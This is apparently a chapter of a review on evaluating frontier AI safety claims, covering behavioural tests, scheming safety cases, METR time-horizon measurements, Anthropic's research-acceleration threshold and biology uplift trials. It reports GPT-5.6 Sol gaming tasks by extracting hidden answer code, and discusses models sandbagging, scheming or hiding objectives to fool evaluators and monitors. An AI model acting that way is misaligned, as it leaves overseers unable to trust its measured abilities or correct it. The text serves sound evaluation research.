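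### Can tests of behaviour prove an absence?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that tests of behaviour, however good, cannot verify that a model has no hidden objectives or that its catastrophic abilities stay within limits, although laws increasingly ask for evidence of such things. A model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In the worked example, such a model would pass as often as a harmless one, so a pass would leave the chance of danger at 10%.

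Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence for narrower claims, such as those about bias or the presence of an ability.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument, based on which inputs the evaluator and the model can tell apart. If the model cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to answer both in the same way, and the evaluator will notice. If the model draws all of the evaluator's distinctions and some finer ones, it can ignore the finer ones and answer like a weaker model, much as a chess grandmaster can play like a beginner. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for a model's ability, but never a maximum. Mahran concludes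 that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume that the model cooperated.

The proof doesn't show that any particular model could deceive its evaluators this well. Mahran's theory allows a model to use any strategy that its perception makes possible, but doesn't establish whether the model could work out that strategy. A model that hides its abilities imperfectly can leave traces. Mahran cites a finding that researchers could expose sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights.

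A safety case also doesn't need certainty, only enough evidence that the system is safe enough. Passing a test that catches only some of the models that hide an ability still makes danger less likely, as long as the test flags harmless models less often. And where the danger is misuse, attackers can't use an ability they can't bring out, at least until they find better methods. Seth and Sankarapu's claim is therefore strongest for a capable model that might have its own reasons to hide something. It has much less force for a weak model, but the developer then needs evidence that the model is too weak to deceive its evaluators, which usually comes from more tests of behaviour.

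Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well as test its behaviour. They cite an experiment in which a simple statistical classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But they concede these methods are too immature to be conclusive, and outside evaluators rarely have the access the methods require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of these methods, still describes tests of behaviour as essential, partly because they are cheap enough for routine screening. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

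### How published arguments fared under review

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published test results to support claims that their models were not too dangerous. The companies mostly failed to explain how the results supported those claims. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, without saying which results would have changed its mind. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant.

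Some developers also seem to have elicited their models' abilities poorly. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. The same model had scored 0.51 in an earlier test by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. Recalculating the score to allow several attempts raised it to about 0.72. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem was, but a reader who saw only the lower scores would have underestimated both models.

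DeepMind made a much more explicit argument in a separate safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. DeepMind then had to show through tests that Gemini lacked at least one of these two capabilities.

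*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent roughly a day a week examining the argument for about three months. The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Nobody had to hide anything when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, or when an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

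The comparison is limited because both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate and covert harm. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

The test evidence was also weaker than it looked. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the safety case. DeepMind also tested the model mainly in isolation. Barrett and colleagues point out that in use, leaked passwords or overly broad access to tools could give the model what it would otherwise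 need situational awareness to obtain.

The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in use. DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging could distort the results but had not ruled it out.

The reviewers applied a demanding standard. They set out to show that the system was not safe, and they judged the argument as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, though it may have been only a research exercise. They praised DeepMind for structuring the argument clearly, releasing its tests and listing many of the weaknesses itself, and they regarded the gaps as typical of the field. They could review the argument only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

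### When more evidence helps

Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one combines several kinds of evidence, so one bad test cannot ruin it. This works if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose evaluators in the worked example use two tests with independent errors, and each test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Only 16 of the 100 dangerous models pass both tests, and a model that passes both has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous, compared with 4.7% after one test. A third such test would lower this to 1.0%, but the three together would wrongly flag 27% of harmless models.

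If both tests make the same mistakes, the second adds no evidence. The same 40 dangerous models pass again, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous stays at 4.7%. A developer who assumed the tests' errors were independent would report less than half the real risk. Sandbagging can cause shared errors, because a model that recognises one test as a test may well recognise the next. A scaffold that limits the model's performance in every task can also cause them.

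A model that deliberately underperformed could have invalidated both sets of tests in DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, because both measured the same model's behaviour. The case needed to show only that Gemini lacked stealth or that it lacked situational awareness, so either set was supposed to be enough if the other failed. Barrett and colleagues contrast this reliance on behavioural tests with other safety-critical industries, where engineers combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how a company designs and builds its products. Those industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

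In Mahran's theory, another monitor helps exactly when it distinguishes at least one pair of cases that all the existing monitors confuse. Adding more judges with the same blind spot therefore doesn't help, but even a mediocre judge can help if its blind spots are different.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, in which the agent's inability to scheme is one of several "legs". Its authors expect to drop that leg from any future version and say that the figure in the argument, less than 1 in 40,000, needs more justification.

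Such figures are hard to justify partly because there is no agreed way to combine different kinds of evidence, which Kaur leaves as an open problem. A developer who multiplies the error rates of several tests assumes that the errors are independent, and should justify that assumption. This is difficult for ten tests that all rely on the model to perform as well as it can, but easier for a test combined with a restriction on the model's network access, because a well-built restriction works whether or not the model has hidden its capabilities.

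## Can a test show that a model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous?

A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit on its abilities, but a capability evaluation gives a lower limit. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail because it had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time, or because it deliberately underperformed.

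### Why a capability score is a minimum

Let S(e) be the score a model gets with elicitation method e. The model's full ability, C, is the highest score that anyone could get from it with any method:

C = max S(e), so S(e) ≤ C

The formula leaves out luck, leaked answers and weak marking, which can push a score above the model's real ability. Without those errors, a high score can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a low score alone can't show that it hasn't.

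In OpenAI's experiment with the ARC-AGI-3 games, a change of harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If a policy had required safeguards at 25%, the model would have needed them only when tested with the second harness. Evaluators can't use this result to correct other scores because the size of the gap varies, and it was much larger when Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo a better scaffold.

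Further training and more attempts can also raise a score. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty, if the attempts are independent. Extra attempts are most useful to people who can easily recognise a success, as hackers usually can, because a break-in either works or doesn't.

A low score can still support a claim of safety if no plausible improvement in elicitation would raise it to the threshold. Tests of autonomy, which measure how much work a model can do without human help, show how this argument works and how it fails as models improve.

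### How METR measures autonomy

METR's main measure of autonomy is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

METR starts with a suite of software tasks and measures or estimates how long each one takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the times range from a few minutes to an entire day. The model then attempts the tasks, and METR records how consistently it completes each one. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to the results. It can be written as

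p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, and β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, because p(t) is one half when t equals H.

Suppose H is four hours and β is 1. The model would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A business that needed an 80% success rate could give it only tasks of up to an hour. But an attacker who could make four independent attempts at each 16-hour task, and recognise a success, would complete 59% of them. The attacker's 50% horizon would therefore be more than 16 hours with the same model. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

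Such errors mattered less when models were weaker. In an earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, partly because the result was in line with the trend. Research projects often take weeks or months, so even the top of the range was far below what a model would need to carry one out alone.

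### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, but only five would take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model completes most of the others, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on those five.

Suppose evaluators had only five tasks, each 16 hours long, and assumed that β is 1. If the model completed two, its estimated horizon would be about 11 hours. With three it would be 24 hours, and with four, 64. If the model completed all five, the formula would give no upper limit. METR's estimates are steadier than this because the shorter tasks help determine the shape of the curve. But if a model completes nearly all of the shorter tasks, they can't show the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

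A suite saturated in this way still gives a lower limit on capability, so it can show that a model is very capable, but evaluators can no longer use it to argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. New tasks are also expensive, because timing a 100-hour task just once takes a skilled person two and a half working weeks.

Anthropic has had the same problem with its tests of AI research. In November 2025, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk noted that the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 described all of these tests as close to saturation. In the same post, which the LessWrong user wunan reproduced, he said he found very little evidence in the card to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August 2026, but with less conviction, partly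 because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the horizon depended mainly on how METR counted cheating. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

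| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It drops the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because the model has not done the task as set. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the score is too low and could give false reassurance.

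Counting cheating as success, on the other hand, credits the model with work it did not do. But finding a way into hidden files also takes skill, and an evaluator testing whether a model can break into a computer would have good reason to count it.

Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

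METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Judging by the lower ends of the two intervals, Sol's horizon was probably at least five hours, but the figures do not establish an upper limit or even how Sol ranks against other models. At 11.3 hours, as Transformer notes, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the other two figures would put it far ahead of Opus. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different result from the same model and the same tasks.

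METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, and that it did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based these conclusions on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These grounds are sensible but weaker than a direct measurement. An argument from the trend assumes that the new model is not an unusual leap, and a test before release should be able to detect such a leap.

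The public also had to trust the arrangement between the two organisations. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

When evaluators lack tasks that are hard enough, they can look at what models achieve in real work. Anthropic's main threshold for AI research depends on such evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has defined the threshold since July 2026. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing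 research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Researchers have struggled to measure how much AI speeds up research. METR ran the study that found a 19% slowdown among experienced programmers using AI, and later began a new experiment. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understated the speed-up.

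Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In one by METR (2026), the median participant thought AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. A separate METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

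The amount of code a company produces is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. That inference assumes each line of code is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

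The most direct evidence on Anthropic's threshold comes from the AECI, the company's version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. The AECI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, and evaluators can compare how fast that number grew in two periods. For example, if it rose by 10 points a year and later by 19, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

METR used this index in a study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on other evidence, was that progress on well-specified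 tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The often-quoted upper figure of 3 comes from this judgement rather than from the index.

Anthropic's own estimate is almost the same. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of "at least" 1.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in another post, gave 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic fitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave 2 or more.

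Anthropic's published position changed several times within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Speed-up | Has Anthropic crossed its threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Not yet believed to be 2 | No |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | | It "may imminently" do so |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 | |
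| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 | No, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | | Yes, because of expected progress |

The August position is from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) argues that the last two statements can both be true. The system card concerns one model, while the prospectus covers the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. The policy applies to both what Anthropic expects and what it observes, so Anthropic could cross the threshold before any existing model had doubled the pace.

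METR and Anthropic got nearly the same number from the same index, but they disagree about whether a figure of about 1.9, with this much uncertainty, was enough to cross the threshold before Anthropic announced that it had.

#### The case that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold

Both central estimates are below 2, and METR lists several reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers evaluators can check, and progress may have been slower on other tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

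The choice of baseline matters a lot this close to a threshold. In the example above, growth of 19 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 10, but it would be 1.6 times a baseline of 12 and 2.1 times a baseline of 9. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, included slower stretches, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9.

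AI may also account for only part of the acceleration. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If progress were 1.9 times as fast and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only 1.54 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claimed in the November card that internal use of the model did not speed up its overall research by a factor of 2. That claim is narrower than saying that the overall pace of progress had not doubled.

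#### The case that it had

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. From the public version, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On this reading, the threshold is met if capabilities are improving about twice as fast and AI is a plausible cause, even if AI does not account for the whole doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the main alternative named in the policy, had not caused the acceleration.

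The estimates could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the AECI had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could not confidently deny a doubling, because about a third of its own fits showed one. He also points out that METR's figure covers an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, and that METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. A system card for a released model can therefore understate the capabilities of the models the company's own researchers are using.

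Employees' own estimates fit this reading, although they seem at first to show a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra explains how such a figure could be compatible with progress only twice as fast.

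Capabilities grow through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose each normally provides half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

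√(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, researchers would have to get 4 times as much done to double the rate and 9 times as much to triple it. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up. That is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement is weak support because her estimate depends on simplified assumptions and people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

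#### What outsiders can conclude

Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence for either reading because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions on two credible grounds, that the details were commercially sensitive and that they could help other developers go faster.

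The finding of an acceleration does not depend on these choices. Both confidence intervals are well above 1, and so is 1.3, the low figure that would not have surprised METR. METR and McCandlish also agree that AI is contributing to the acceleration. The evidence does not establish whether the speed-up had reached 2 by early November, or how much of it AI had caused.

These results require Anthropic to act if the rule is that it must do so unless it can rule out a doubling, but not if it must act only once it has shown one. The policy includes expected progress, so it leans towards acting early, with good reason, because a change in the rate of progress becomes clear only after the company has built several models at the new rate. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

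METR looked back at the models Anthropic had on 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August report could therefore have been wrong about the threshold even if it was right about the danger.

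A waiting period would give evaluators more time to assess a model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between training an advanced model and using it for research on future ones. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, so a 90-day wait would have been long enough for it, but a 14-day wait would not.

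## Do biological tests measure the risk of weapons?

Testing whether a model can answer questions about biology is much easier than testing whether it can help somebody do laboratory work. An evaluator can put hundreds of written questions to a model in an afternoon. But a person who wanted to make a biological weapon would also need equipment, materials, practice and time, which a correct answer does not supply.

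An uplift trial measures the effect on people directly, but it needs a control group of similar people who do the same task without the model. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a task with a model and the internet. If 28 of another 100 complete it with the internet alone, the model made almost no difference. If only 5 do, it made success six times as likely:

uplift ratio = success rate with the model and the internet / success rate with the internet alone

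Researchers should assign people to the two groups at random. Otherwise the more skilled participants might choose to use the model, and their skill would make it seem more helpful than it is.

### Early warnings about open models

In 2023, some researchers warned about biological risks from chatbots, relying on studies that had no such control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al.) described a class exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested possible pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. No other students tried the same task with only a search engine.

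In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal and colleagues had participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that anybody can download and modify. One version had its safeguards, and the researchers had trained the other to drop them. The safeguarded version usually refused, while the modified one gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for. The researchers argued that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread dangerous abilities, however well the developers had safeguarded those models.

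That experiment compared a restricted model with an unrestricted one, so it is good evidence that people can remove safeguards from an open model. It had no control group that used only internet search, so it could not show how much the unrestricted model added, which a government would need to know before restricting such models. It therefore does not show whether the warnings were false alarms.

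In a January 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, the research organisation RAND had teams play the part of attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams used a language model and the internet, and others used the internet alone. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

This was evidence against a large effect from 2023 models. It did not refute Gopal and colleagues' warning, which concerned future models. With so few teams, RAND could also easily have missed a modest effect. And the teams only had to write a plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that public studies with human participants, including RAND's and the class exercise, had mostly tested planning on paper and finding information.

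### What companies' tests leave out

Developers' own tests had the same limitation. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, looked at what eight developers had published. Question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the common benchmarks. Its questions are about solving practical problems in laboratory work, and its makers tried to choose ones whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

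Other benchmarks were further from real work, and some of their questions resembled a science quiz. In one test, the model had to find errors that the test's makers had inserted into published laboratory instructions, but Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version. Models had also come close to the maximum score on most of these benchmarks.

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is a good sign, while a high score is ambiguous. A model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to help much, but a knowledgeable model may still fail to help a novice in a laboratory. A low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's abilities well.

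Outsiders could learn even less from the tests that were not public benchmarks. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the threshold at five times that score, or 125%, and had not explained whether scores could exceed 100%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual tests. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run biological evaluations.

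Developers have a good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but this does not explain why they would leave out the range of possible scores. They also have an incentive to test too little, since finding a danger can commit them to costly safeguards.

People who doubt that language models make biological weapons much more likely mainly argue that making such weapons requires hands-on laboratory skill, which people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words, and well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Company tests barely addressed either obstacle. Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

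They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but didn't rule it out either. They therefore largely supported Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They thought researchers would probably have to test people in a laboratory to learn more.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran such a trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked language models for the other group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

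The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks.

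| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The group with models did better in four of the five tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only for growing cells, and only among participants who attended regularly. The group with models also grew their cells about six days sooner.

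The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. This analysis gave an 85.5% chance that language models helped with a typical task. But Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a test they had planned. The interval also includes no effect and a slight hindrance.

#### Why the result shows neither safety nor danger

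Only nine people completed the core sequence. Two more successes among participants with access to models would have put that group ahead. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the interval for the main result includes rates with models from about 1.6% to about 17%.

The researchers had expected much more success, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models completing the sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. These predictions overestimated both the novices' ability and the benefit of the models, which is a reason to be careful with expert opinion when no trial exists.

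With so few successes, the trial was likely to miss even a substantial effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, completion would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A policymaker who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely could therefore lower the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40% after learning that the result was not significant.

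The conditions could also have made the novices' work easier or harder than an attacker's. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and had less reason to persist than an attacker. Ho and Berg had warned before the trial that such studies could err in either direction for these reasons.

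Even a precise ratio doesn't account for how many people might attempt the task. A ratio of 1.42 means about four extra successes for every ten that would have happened anyway. If almost nobody makes an attempt, the increase may be less than one extra success in many years. Whether society can accept even one depends on how much harm it would cause.

The trial does give good evidence against using benchmark scores as a measure of uplift. Participants who could use o3 did not complete the core sequence more often than the internet group, even though o3 had scored far above the expert virologists on the VCT. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices may not know enough to do either. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single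 model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

The novices may also not have used the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and participants had received only four hours of training in using language models. But those who used the models more did not grow cells more successfully, so more use alone would probably not have improved their results.

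#### Why it says little about models of late 2026

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held these novices back. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make significantly fewer errors when analysing sequences, and they expect people to get better at using models. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

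Newer benchmark scores cannot bring the result up to date either. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the VCT, well above o3's 43.8%. But o3's high score did not translate into a detectable benefit for the novices, so nobody can calculate how much more a model with 58% would help them, and only another trial with current models could show that.

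### Reading a test as an experiment

People could easily quote the trial as proof either that AI doesn't help with biological weapons or that it makes success 40% more likely. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, argues that evaluations are experiments and that readers should ask what they measured and which claims the measurement supports.

One of her examples is a treatment that leaves cells with less of a certain protein. Even if the measurement is correct, the researchers could be wrong to conclude that the treatment stops the cells from making the protein, because the cells could instead be breaking it down faster. Likewise, a multiple-choice test might overstate what a model could tell a user who can't supply a list of possible answers. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome.

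Batalis does not regard these limits as a fault in the tests. A well-designed test can answer a narrow question, and knowing its limits helps researchers choose the next one. Hong and colleagues' trial tested whether access to mid-2025 models helped novices complete certain tasks in a stocked laboratory within eight weeks. Claims about terrorists, experts or newer models need further evidence.

Her two questions can't settle what a regulator should do until that evidence is available. Most decisions concern real attackers and the newest models, so regulators have to extrapolate beyond existing measurements. The questions at least help them see how far they are extrapolating.

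### The expert teams that tested Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its models have crossed this threshold, so it assumes they have and applies the corresponding safeguards. A model crosses the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team trying to make new kinds of weapons could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to CB-2, so verdicts on older models may not be directly comparable with those on newer ones.

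Anthropic tests for CB-2 partly by having expert teams tackle a difficult but harmless problem with the model's help. In November 2026, it reported the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in the model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes. There were two scenarios, with 16 participants each. One involved viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths, a group of metals.

No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at recognising which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.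 It decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

The estimates of time saved rely on the judgement of graders and participants, who may have misjudged how much the model helped, as the programmers in METR's earlier study did. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. A control group working without Mythos 5.2 would have given much better evidence of the time saved.

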